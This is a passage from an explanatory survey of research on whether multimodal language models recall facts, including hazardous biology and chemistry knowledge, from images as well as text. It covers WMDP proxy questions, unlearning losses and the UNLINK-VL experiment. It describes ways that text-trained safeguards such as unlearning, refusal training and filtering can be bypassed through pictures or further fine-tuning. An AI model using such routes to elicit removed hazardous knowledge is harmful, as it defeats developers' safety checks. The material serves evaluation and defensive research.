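# Testing whether multimodal language models recall hazardous scientific knowledge from images

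## What is being tested, and how an image reaches a language model

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. A user can therefore ask it for the same fact in two ways. They can name the subject, as in "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?", or send a photograph of the glacier and ask "In which country is this glacier?" The answer, Argentina, is in neither the wording nor the photograph, so the model has to produce it from its weights, the numbers set during training. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) uses this glacier to illustrate how differently models can handle the two forms. *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) calls a question that names its subject a textual reference, and one that only shows it a visual reference.

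Suppose a developer retrains a model to forget the glacier's location, and the model then gets the written question wrong. The photograph might still elicit "Argentina". Developers try to keep some biology and chemistry out of their models, chiefly knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and they check the result mostly with written questions. If a photograph, figure or schematic can elicit knowledge that written questions no longer do, those checks overstate how much the developer has removed. Leaving images out of the test matters little if they elicit less than words do. Unaltered models generally recall less from a picture than from a name, but this may not hold for an altered model, because the alteration may change how it responds to words without changing how it responds to pictures.

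### From pixels to the language model

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers called an embedding for each token, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers to predict the next token. To accept a picture, the system has to convert it into embeddings of the same form. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes the template that most current models follow: an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

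The encoder cuts the image into small squares, or patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. For each patch the encoder computes a vector, z₁ to z₂₅₆, that describes the patch in the light of the rest of the image. The connector converts these vectors to the width that the language model expects. In the simplest design it multiplies each one by a single learned matrix W, and the language model then receives one sequence:

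W z₁, W z₂, …, W z₂₅₆, e₁, e₂, …, eₘ

Here e₁ to eₘ are the embeddings of the m tokens in the question. Some connectors compress the image first. One design in *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) passes on 64 vectors per image, however many patches the encoder started with.

W z₁ need not match the embedding of any word, and the photograph of the glacier is not converted into the tokens "Perito Moreno Glacier". If the model identifies the glacier at all, it does so inside the language model's layers, and Venhoff and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with visual recall to how late this can happen. The picture and the name thus enter the same network as different numbers, so training that changes how the network processes one does not necessarily change how it processes the other.

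Models also differ in when their developers joined the parts. Venhoff and colleagues sort them into adapter, cross-attention and native models.

A developer builds an adapter model by attaching an encoder to a finished language model through a small connector. Ashok and colleagues tested two well-known families that differ in whether the language model is also trained. InstructBLIP trains only the connector and leaves the encoder and language model unchanged, so the language model's weights hold the same facts as before it was given vision. LLaVA trains a linear connector and also updates the language model, which can change those facts.

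Cross-attention models also build on a finished language model, but the text draws on the image through new layers inserted between the old ones, rather than through image vectors placed in the text sequence. Each text position produces a query, which the new layer compares with keys computed from the image. The layer then adds a weighted mix of the matching image values to that text position. According to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), the design goes back to Flamingo (2022) and typically puts one new block after every four old ones. The new blocks add roughly a quarter to the language model's size. The old layers can stay frozen, which preserves the model's performance on text. A written test of such a model therefore mostly measures the original language model.

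Native models learn from images and text together from the start. Venhoff and colleagues count OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick among them, and list no earlier text-only model from which any of the three was built. A native model may have learned a fact from text, from captioned photographs, or from both, so a developer who wants to remove the fact has to consider both kinds of source.

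These labels vary across the technical literature. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) uses "early fusion" for what Venhoff and colleagues call an adapter model, and it lists Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba under native fusion, while Venhoff and colleagues count Qwen2.5-VL as an adapter model. For a test of removed knowledge, the label matters less than which parts the developer trained, on what data, and whether the knowledge was removed before or after vision was added.

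### What a right answer can rest on

A model can answer a question about an image correctly in several ways, only one of which is relevant to whether a fact is still in its weights.

Recognition is identifying what the image shows, in this case the Perito Moreno Glacier. Recall is producing a stored fact, such as that the glacier is in Argentina. Reasoning is working out an answer from information the model already has. For example, Ashok and colleagues show a handwritten 5 and ask for "the digit in the image + 17". The model has to recognise the digit and then add, but it needs no fact about the world. The image may also supply the answer itself. If the photograph includes a park entrance sign with the word "Argentina", a model that never learned where the glacier is can read the country off the sign.

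Of these, reading is the most likely to mislead a tester of scientific knowledge, because scientific figures come with labels, axes and legends. A model can read the names of the stages from a labelled diagram of photosynthesis, but if the labels are painted out, it has to recognise the stages and recall their names. Text-only tests have the same problem, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) offers a good way to separate the two cases. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one twice, once without the abstract ("closed-book") and once with it in the prompt ("open-book"). Models trained without the relevant documents did far better with the abstract than without it. A labelled figure is like the open-book condition, so success with it isn't evidence that removed knowledge has survived. That success may still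 matter for safety, since it means the model can work with material that a user supplies.

A right answer can also be a lucky or educated guess. The wording of a visual question may narrow the possibilities so much that the image hardly matters. For example, "What colour is the fruit in the picture?" has few likely answers. Ashok and colleagues screen for this by pairing the question with an uninformative image, such as random pixels. If the model still answers correctly, they discard the question.

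Failures need to be interpreted with as much care. Ashok and colleagues list four reasons why a model may get a visual question wrong: it misidentified the subject, it does not hold the fact, it made a reasoning error, or it recognised the subject and holds the fact but failed to connect them. A safety tester hopes that the model does not hold the fact, but the cause can easily be one of the others. Ashok and colleagues therefore ask the model to name the subject of the image and discard the question if it cannot, as do Venhoff and colleagues. Without that check, a tester would mistake a failure caused by a blurred photograph for a successful safeguard.

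### Wrong answers and refusals

A model can also decline to answer, and a refusal doesn't show whether it has the knowledge. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, declines 40 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its accuracy is 45% if refusals count as errors and 75% if they are excluded. The lower figure describes what a user would get from the model, while the higher one is closer to the knowledge stored in its weights, though not exact, because the declined questions may have been harder or easier than the rest.

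Developers treat refusals inconsistently, sometimes even within one document. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a large model whose weights the company has published. On one biology test with free-form answers, the company used a second model to mark refusals separately from errors, counting a response as a refusal only if it explicitly stated unwillingness to answer. It reported accuracy both with and without the refusals. On three multiple-choice biology tests, it scored every response except the exact correct choice as wrong, including refusals, so a low score could reflect either a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer.

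The effect is not always large. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found low refusal rates overall, with 3–4% for one comparison model on two of Meta's own biology tests. In the report's cybersecurity exercises, some answers gave general advice on strategy when the task called for the actual steps. Meta describes these as possible "soft refusals", which fit poorly into any scoring scheme whose only categories are right, wrong and refused.

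Images also make it possible to mistake a model's failure to recognize what is shown for a refusal. A tester who searched the answers for "I can't" would wrongly count "I can't tell what this shows" as a refusal. Reflection AI's rule counts only stated unwillingness, so it would classify that reply correctly.

### The safeguards under test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) discusses three ways to keep a language model from passing on hazardous knowledge: unlearning, filtering the training data, and training the model to refuse. Each could fail with images for a different reason.

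Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. The developer assembles a forget set, the items the model should lose, and a retain set, the items it should keep. *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining from scratch is often impractical, so developers use unlearning to approximate it. The approximation is rough because many topics share the same representations in a model. When Li and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge, the model also lost a good deal of introductory virology. Further training can undo the removal, and developers often train a language model further when they attach vision to it. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia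 text quickly defeated one method of suppressing knowledge. With images, the main uncertainty is cross-modal transfer, the degree to which a removal made with one kind of input also holds for another.

Data filtering acts earlier, by removing hazardous documents before training so that the model never learns what they contain. O'Brien and colleagues searched their training data for terms typical of hazardous biology. In the finer of their two schemes, a small classifier then decided whether to remove documents containing several such terms. EleutherAI, the research group that led this work, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that a model ignorant of dangerous material is unlikely to help even if someone has broken down all its refusals. In a developer's report, however, "filtering" can mean much less. Reflection AI describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and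 leaves filters tailored to individual harms for the future. For a model that also learns from pictures, it also matters whether the filter examined the figures or only the text around them.

Refusal training changes a model's response without removing the underlying knowledge. In 2024, Li and colleagues called it the primary safeguard. In a typical example, Reflection AI first trained a model on reasoned refusals, mixed with harmless requests that look harmful, and then rewarded it for refusing or redirecting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. The reward has to cover both, since a model that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly. Such training depends on the model detecting that a request is harmful. The model has less evidence of harm when the wording is innocent and the subject appears only in an image, so a failure to refuse may have nothing to do with whether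 the model recalls more from images.

### Proxy questions and the WMDP benchmark

A good exam on how to build a weapon would teach people to build one if it were published with its answers. Testers therefore use proxy questions, which ask about safer knowledge that tends to go with the hazardous kind. For example, if growing large crystals of alum, a harmless salt popular in school experiments, were dangerous, an examiner could ask how alum's solubility changes with temperature, or what a seed crystal does, instead of asking for the recipe. Someone who can't answer either question is unlikely to know how to grow the crystals, but answering both correctly doesn't prove that someone can.

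The best-known set of such questions for language models is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a text-only benchmark that Li and colleagues released in 2024. They reported 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, written by academics and technical consultants at a cost of more than $200,000. Later users work with a smaller set. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) lists 1,273 questions in biology and 408 in chemistry. The question writers looked for knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the hazardous material. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the set against American export rules.

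Each question offers four options. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the tester compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token and takes the most probable letter as its answer. Random guessing scores 25%. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing models with published weights, uses the same kind of scoring, partly because it gives an answer even when the model would have refused. Models rarely refuse WMDP questions, however, because the questions are benign in themselves. Testers who can see only the model's written reply cannot use this method because it requires the token probabilities.

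Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with misuse. They are more careful about high scores, since a model may hold all the pieces and be unable to put them together. Their main demonstration used Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Before unlearning it scored 65.5% on the biology questions, and afterwards 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge slipped only from 58.5% to 57.0%. A simple model of guessing helps in reading the biology figures. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy is

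accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 4

On this reckoning Zephyr-7B knew about 54% of the answers before and about 6% after.

Two further checks supported this interpretation. Expert reviewers had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions did seem to work as a proxy for the more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to pick the right option from the model's internal activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. This is decent evidence against the idea that the answers were still stored in the model and just missing from its output. All of these checks used written questions.

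The guessing formula assumes that a model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, and this is the part of WMDP that has held up least well. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. Under the formula above, that score counts as knowing 28% of the answers, even though the rule uses no biology. They therefore built two repaired versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and hides the list of options. It measures how probable the model finds each answer on its own, so the model can't compare their lengths.

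The same finding makes Zephyr-7B's 29.3% look oddly low, since a model that had lost its knowledge of biology but kept its skill at multiple-choice tests could be expected to score higher. A fall almost to chance suggests that unlearning disrupted the model's overall handling of these questions, beyond deleting the facts they ask for. Li and colleagues report that their unlearned models produced gibberish when the researchers tried to force answers to two such questions. If unlearning partly trained the model to react to a certain kind of text, a picture may or may not trigger that reaction.

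Developers still run WMDP, but as one of the easier tests in a larger battery. Amazon's Nova Premier scores 84% on the biology questions and 66% on the chemistry questions, respectively two and three points above the company's previous model. Meta lists WMDP as a public test of knowledge, alongside private tests of dual-use skills and of tasks closer to real weapons work. O'Brien and colleagues use it to measure factual knowledge and point out that actual biological risk may depend on other abilities, including reasoning over images. Even after the repairs, WMDP's questions are still written in words, so a score near chance is evidence about textual references. Extending that result to visual references requires a new test.

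## Experiments on recall from names and from pictures

Several research teams have compared recall from names with recall from pictures in models that had no knowledge removed. They used harmless subjects such as landmarks, dishes, celebrities and wild animals.

Ashok and colleagues took their subjects from public image collections of everyday things, dishes and landmarks. They had a language model draft questions from each subject's Wikipedia entry, such as which Hindu festival people associate with snakes. They added the sums with handwritten digits as a fourth set. They tested seven models: three versions of LLaVA, two of InstructBLIP, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

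In addition to checking for recognition and guessing, the team showed each model the picture with a question that named the subject, and kept the question only if the model answered correctly. On average, 792 questions per model and collection passed all three filters. A wrong answer is therefore unlikely to be due to a blurred photograph or a fact the model never learned.

The models answered 84.70% of the questions correctly when given the subject's name and an uninformative picture, but only 42.05% when given the right picture and no name. This scoring accepted any reply that contained the reference answer or formed part of it. Under exact matching, the scores fell to 52.87% and 23.85%, so accuracy with pictures was still about half of accuracy with names. The gap was widest for digits, at 98.66% against 31.28%, even though each model had already identified the digit and got the written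 sum right. The prompts told the models to answer directly, without written working, which later experiments show matters a good deal.

The third filter also biases the comparison towards the written questions, because it keeps only facts that the model can produce when given the name, so the score from names is bound to be high. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, did not use this filter. They collected more than 15,000 pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos, and kept a subject if the model could name it, whether or not the model knew the answers. The gap was smaller but still present. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions from names and 27.6% from pictures. The larger LLaVA-1.6-34B scored 65.6% and 53.4%, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL had a narrower gap, with 47.6% and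 43.3%. Comparisons between models are only rough, because each was tested on the subjects it recognised, which numbered 3,143 for Qwen2-VL and 925 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

A common error in that experiment was to name the person in the picture when asked for that person's spouse or parent. The model had recognised the person but had not gone on to identify the relative.

### Fourteen models compared with their text-only counterparts

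Venhoff and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They drew images from Wikipedia, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a factual question about each, and scored every model on 1,000 questions about subjects it had identified. For adapter and cross-attention models, the score from names is that of the language model the developer started from. Native models have no such predecessor, so the same model answered from names and from pictures. The team then repeated the test, asking for a few sentences of reasoning before each answer.

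| Model | Type | Name, direct (%) | Picture, direct (%) | Name, with reasoning (%) | Picture, with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-NEXT-8B | Adapter | 41 | 24 | 45 | 30 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
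| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75 | 71 | 79 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66 | 63 | 70 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

11 of the 14 models did worse from pictures than from names when they answered directly. The four LLaVA models lost more than a third of their score, GPT-4o lost four points, the two Gemma-3 models lost nothing, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained four points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about two points if the runs are independent, so the smallest gaps in the table may be noise, but the LLaVA models' losses are far too large to be.

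Size alone does not remove the gap, since Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, still lost 12 points. Venhoff and colleagues suspect that the amount of training on images and text together matters more. They note that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL on over 4 trillion tokens of such data, which might explain why it behaves more like a native model than like the other adapter models.

For adapter models, the comparison mixes two possible losses. Updating the language model while attaching vision may make it lose some facts, and the model may also recall the remaining facts less well from a picture than from a name. Cohen and colleagues gave the same finished model both the name and the picture, which helps separate the two losses. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 39% of its score in their test and 37% in Venhoff and colleagues' test. The questions differed, but the similar results suggest that most of the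 loss comes from using a picture.

Reasoning changed the results considerably. GPT-4o scored 79% from both names and pictures, and Pixtral-Large nearly closed its gap between the two. Five models did better from pictures than from names, most clearly Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 43% from pictures and 35% from names. LLaVA-1.5-7B was the exception, falling from 19% to 18%, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

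Some models now score higher from pictures than from names, but differences between the tests may explain some of the gap. Models given a picture had to describe the image, identify the subject, summarise what they knew and then answer, in three to four sentences, while models given a name had to provide only background knowledge and an answer, in two to three. A picture can also give hints that a name does not. Cohen and colleagues noticed that when a person is pictured in a French national team shirt, a model can guess their native language from the shirt. In addition, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from names comes from an older text-only model, which may never have learned some of the facts that the vision-language model picked up in later training. Gemma-3 used the same model for both tests and scored four or five points higher from pictures. That difference is modest, but it is enough to make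 it unsafe to assume that pictures always elicit less from models that reason before they answer.

The scores also cover only images whose subjects the models could name. Pixtral-12B failed this check on about 24% of the images. Venhoff and colleagues reviewed 100 of the rejected cases and found that many answers were imprecise, such as a county given in place of a town, and few were completely wrong. Users' photographs are not filtered this way, so recall from pictures in ordinary use would be lower than the table suggests.

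### The two-hop account

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the gap to the order of a network's computations. Each layer of a text-only model contains attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The model recalls a fact in two main steps. Given "In which country is the Perito Moreno Glacier?", the feed-forward blocks in the early layers add facts about the glacier to the vectors at the positions of its name. In later layers, attention at the end of the question retrieves the relevant fact, and the model outputs "Argentina".

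A photograph gives the early blocks no name to work on. In the LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.08 between image vectors and word embeddings, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The model therefore needs several layers to identify the glacier (the first hop) before it can retrieve the country (the second). But it runs its layers once, in order, so if it identifies the glacier only halfway through, the early blocks that would have added "Argentina" have already run. The model can then give the wrong country even though it recognises the glacier and has stored the fact.

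This would also explain why reasoning helps. Once the model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is part of the text, so for the next token the early layers can process it as they would a name in the question.

Three experiments support the account. In the first, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the name or the picture and estimated which parts of the network mattered most for recovering the answer. The text-only models, given names, relied on early layers at the name and on middle-to-late layers at the end of the question. The three LLaVA models, given pictures, relied only on the middle-to-late layers at the end of the question. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had lost little or nothing in the benchmark, also used the early layers when given pictures.

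In the second experiment, the team looked for the layer at which each model recognises the object in a picture. They trained a simple classifier at each layer to tell which of 50 kinds of object the picture showed. In the LLaVA models, these classifiers did poorly on the early layers and improved sharply from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well from the earliest layers.

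The classifier results are correlational, and the first experiment only approximated the causal effect of each part of the network. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore intervened in the network directly. For each of the three LLaVA models, they took 100 questions that the original language model answered correctly from the name and the LLaVA model got wrong from the picture. They ran the language model on the name, saved the outputs of its early feed-forward blocks, and copied them into the LLaVA model as it processed the picture. This procedure, called activation patching, corrected 35% of the errors on average. Copying the same outputs to randomly chosen positions corrected 16%, and feeding the LLaVA model's own later representations of the picture back into earlier layers corrected 13%.

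So early feed-forward outputs do seem to be part of what is missing, but the size of the effect should be read cautiously. Almost two thirds of the errors remained, and nearly half of the improvement also appeared with random placement. The method placed the copied outputs where it estimated they would push the LLaVA model most strongly towards the language model's answer, which was always correct on these questions. The team also reported the best-performing range of layers for each model. Both choices favour the method over random placement. The experiment covered only LLaVA-style models, so it gives no causal evidence about native models or the small gaps some of them show.

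Cohen and colleagues had reached a similar view a year earlier, but they also found a result that does not fit it well. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they replaced the internal representation of one picture with that of another at successive layers. When they made the replacement at any layer up to 14, the model always named the replacement picture. It switched to naming the original only when they made the replacement around layer 20. The information that decides the answer therefore stays in the picture's token positions until late in the model.

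Cohen and colleagues then separated the subjects that LLaVA-MORE could identify from very early representations (before layer 5) from those that needed more processing. The gap between accuracy from names and accuracy from pictures was slightly larger for the subjects recognised early, at 18.2 points against 15.4 with one image encoder and 18.3 against 17.0 with another. It should have been smaller if late recognition were the whole problem. Accuracy was higher for these subjects both from names and from pictures, probably because the model knew them better. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be available early but not reach the question's token positions until the middle layers. If so, the delay comes as much from passing on the identity as from working it out.

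Later work adds some evidence that models use the picture in their late layers, but the cause is less clear. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) found that attention to the picture in Google's small PaliGemma-3B rose only in the last layers. They propose that the early layers concentrate on words because words need early processing to acquire meaning, while picture vectors arrive already rich in it. However, when they disabled the attention heads most devoted to the picture, accuracy on questions about images rose from 68% to 72% and then returned to 68%, which is weak evidence for any causal explanation.

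### Replications on newer models

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, repeated the comparison on Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. They reused Cohen and colleagues' collection and added questions about plant and animal species, which are closer to scientific knowledge than questions about celebrities. For each picture, they first checked that the model recognised the subject, then asked a question about the subject without naming it. If the model answered incorrectly, they asked again using the subject's name, with the picture still shown.

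Depending on the model, 14.4% to 21.0% of the questions about well-known subjects were ones where the model recognised the subject and answered wrongly from the picture, but answered correctly once it had the name. For species, the range was 13.0% to 21.3%. These are large shares, given that the best model correctly answered only 34.9% of the first set and 20.8% of the species questions from the picture alone. The low scores partly reflect a strict filter, which removed every question that any of the four models could answer with a blank white image.

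In both sets, however, the most common failure was usually that the model answered incorrectly even when given the name. A tester who saw only the failures on pictures could not tell these missing facts from facts the model could recall if given the name.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four models that write out long reasoning before they answer: Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Meta's Muse Glimmer. They asked 1,257 questions about subjects shown only in pictures and had another model read the reasoning behind each wrong answer. On average, 76.3% of the errors came from misidentifying the subject. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models corrected an average of 84.9% of those errors. Naming the subject would therefore have fixed about 65% of all errors (the product of the two averages).

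These models have the most trouble with the first hop, naming what the image shows. This fits the two-hop account, since a model that writes down the right name can then retrieve the fact as it would from a written question. The result seems to conflict with Vo and colleagues, who found failed recognition in only 6.4% to 26.4% of their questions. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams tested recognition. Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the plant in the image [plant name]?", with three wrong names as a control. Min and colleagues' models had to come up with the name themselves, which is harder than confirming one.

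Recognition also varies from one attempt to the next. Min and colleagues selected subjects that a model identified in only some of eight attempts. Just before the first wrong guess in the reasoning from a failed attempt, they inserted a distinguishing detail, such as the keys that traditionally mark Saint Peter in a painting. This raised correct identifications by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised them by 2.1 points. They also trained two small Qwen3.5 models to look for such details. The models' average scores on factual questions about pictures rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training included no factual questions. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recall a fact from a picture, and training can improve such recall without teaching the model new facts.

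When experiments don't exclude images that a model fails to recognize, even strong recent models do much worse with pictures than with text. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models scored about 8 to 28 points lower when questions about cultural objects used a picture instead of text alone. The largest drop was for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which otherwise did well. Failed recognition probably accounts for much of the drop, because every model had trouble identifying the objects. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 21 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version on written descriptions of the objects, but less than two points higher on recognition. *Tanawpamana* (2026), a benchmark on heritage sites in the Philippines, also found that models located a site more reliably from its name than from its image.

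With reasoning, GPT-4o therefore recalled facts equally well from names and from pictures for subjects it can name. Specialised scientific images may be harder to recognise than famous buildings. If so, a model would score low on a picture test even when it has stored the facts.

### Drawing what a model cannot describe

All of these experiments use pictures as input and text as output. Some systems also generate pictures, and these can show the opposite asymmetry, recalling details more accurately in pictures than in words. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. They graded both against the same list of details, for example that Harry Potter holds a sword. The drawings failed about 6% of the items and the descriptions 45%. Most errors in the descriptions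 were invented details, including characters who do not appear on the poster.

The posters are evidence about only one released system, ChatGPT, because the Gemini and Grok models the team tried could not reproduce them accurately. OpenAI has also not published how ChatGPT produces images, so the drawing could depend on a partly separate model. Aerni and colleagues therefore used two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, which handle both images and text. They trained each to draw 600 invented people from their names, changing only the language model's weights so that anything learned had to be stored there. The hair, eyes and accessories the trained models drew mostly matched the training portraits. When the team asked about the same features in multiple-choice questions, the models were about a third as accurate, barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

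A second experiment checked whether the models had only memorised whole images. The team assigned made-up words to shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and left some combinations out of training. The models drew these new combinations well, so they had learned how each word should affect a drawing. They still could not explain the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but did worse than chance when asked which position a word stood for.

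The models were trained to go from names to pictures, but never from names to descriptions. Aerni and colleagues compare the effect to a known weakness of language models, which can learn that "A is B" and then fail to produce "B is A". A model that had also read good descriptions of the same subjects might do better. If the finding extends to technical content, a model could describe a simple radio circuit poorly in writing and still draw it correctly. The team did not test schematics, where one misplaced connection can make a drawing useless. In a small case study with a harmless stand-in for unsafe content, they also found that a safeguard trained only on text can leave a model able to draw that content. A test that grades only written answers would not detect either problem.

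### Facts that only a picture brings out

On average, an unaltered LLaVA-style model can be expected to recall less from pictures than from written questions. It could still recall a few facts only when it sees the subject, but most of these experiments could not have counted such facts. Ashok and colleagues discarded every question that the model got wrong when it had both the name and the picture. Vo and colleagues, and Min and colleagues, tested the name only after the model had failed with the picture. Venhoff and colleagues report total scores, in which gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Cohen and colleagues did find some subjects on which the model did better with the picture, which they attribute to visible hints like the football shirt.

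Facts of this kind are probably rare in an unaltered model. They could be much more common after a developer has removed knowledge by training on text, because the model may use different paths to recall a fact from a name and from a picture. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicts between a prompt and their stored knowledge, cites earlier work that found separate circuits for the two kinds of recall.

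LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 19% of Venhoff and colleagues' questions from pictures, apparently without much use of the early feed-forward blocks involved in recall from names. If a developer removed a fact by changing how those blocks respond to a name, the model might still recall it from a photograph. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where names and pictures rely on similar parts of the network, the same change should carry over to pictures more fully. If this reasoning is right, removal in text could carry over worst in the older adapter models, which also recall least from pictures. Confirming this would require an experiment that removes a fact and then asks for it both by name and by picture.

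## Experiments on removing facts: does forgetting in text carry over to images?

Researchers who remove a fact from a model and then test for it with both text and images need subjects that the model recognises by name and by picture. Most have therefore used facts about people, some famous and some invented, whose birthplaces and occupations are easy to ask about. Much of this work began as privacy research, prompted by laws that let people demand the deletion of their data, but developers can apply the same methods to hazardous knowledge.

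### Four training objectives

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y after prompt x. In ordinary training the loss is −log p(y | x), which falls as the correct response becomes more likely. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, removes the minus sign:

loss = log p(y | x)

Suppose x is "The Perito Moreno Glacier is in" and y is "Argentina". Each time the probability of "Argentina" drops by a factor of ten, the loss drops by about 2.3, however unlikely the word has already become. The loss has no lower limit, so gradient ascent keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can badly damage the model's other abilities.

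Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as the response becomes rarer. It compares the model with its original version, whose probabilities are p₀, through the change in log probability since unlearning began:

g = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

loss = (2/β) · log(1 + e^(βg))

Here β is a positive number that sets how quickly the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. This loss cannot fall below zero. With β = 1, once "Argentina" is a hundred times less likely than at the start, NPO's gradient is only about 2% as large as that of gradient ascent.

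Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a preferred response as well as an unwanted one. In unlearning, the preferred response can be a fluent falsehood, for instance that the glacier is in Chile. If g_true and g_false are the changes in log probability for the two responses, then

loss = −log σ(β · (g_false − g_true))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the falsehood gains on the truth. NPO drops the preferred response and keeps only the penalty on the true one.

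Refusal tuning is ordinary training with a new target:

loss = −log p("I don't know" | x)

It teaches the model to say that it does not know, whether or not it still holds the fact.

Many methods add a second term to the objective to protect other knowledge. Sarwar and colleagues write the general objective as F_forget + λ · F_retain, where the first term suppresses the forget set, the second preserves the retain set, and λ balances them. Gradient ascent with such a term is called gradient difference. The content of the retain set strongly affects whether a removal carries over from one type of input to the other.

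None of these formulas depends on the type of prompt. The prompt x can be a sentence that names the glacier, or a photograph with a sentence about "the glacier in the picture". A developer can therefore use the same method with either type of prompt and test the result on both.

### The UNLINK-VL experiment

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, did this for 250 well-known subjects, including people, landmarks, organisations, films and games. To build their benchmark, UNLINK-VL, they used GPT-4o to turn each fact about a subject in a set drawn from Wikidata, a public database, into a pair of questions. One question names the subject, and the other shows a picture of it and uses wording such as "the person in the image".

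The team kept a subject only if models from both the Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision families recognised it from its name alone and from its picture alone. Each subject has two pictures that passed this check. The team used one for unlearning and the other for testing, so a model could not pass the test simply by reacting to a picture it was trained on.

The training passages also came in matching pairs. For example, one text passage states that Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania, and its picture version replaces her name with "the person in the picture" and includes her photograph. Gradient ascent and NPO trained the model to make such true passages less likely, DPO trained it to prefer altered ones, and refusal tuning trained it to answer questions with replies like "I don't know". The team ran each method with full-parameter training, which can change every weight in the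 model, and with LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

Unlearning and testing can each use either text alone or pictures with accompanying text, which gives four combinations. The written check that developers usually run corresponds to using text alone for both. It might miss knowledge that a model can still recall from pictures after unlearning with text alone.

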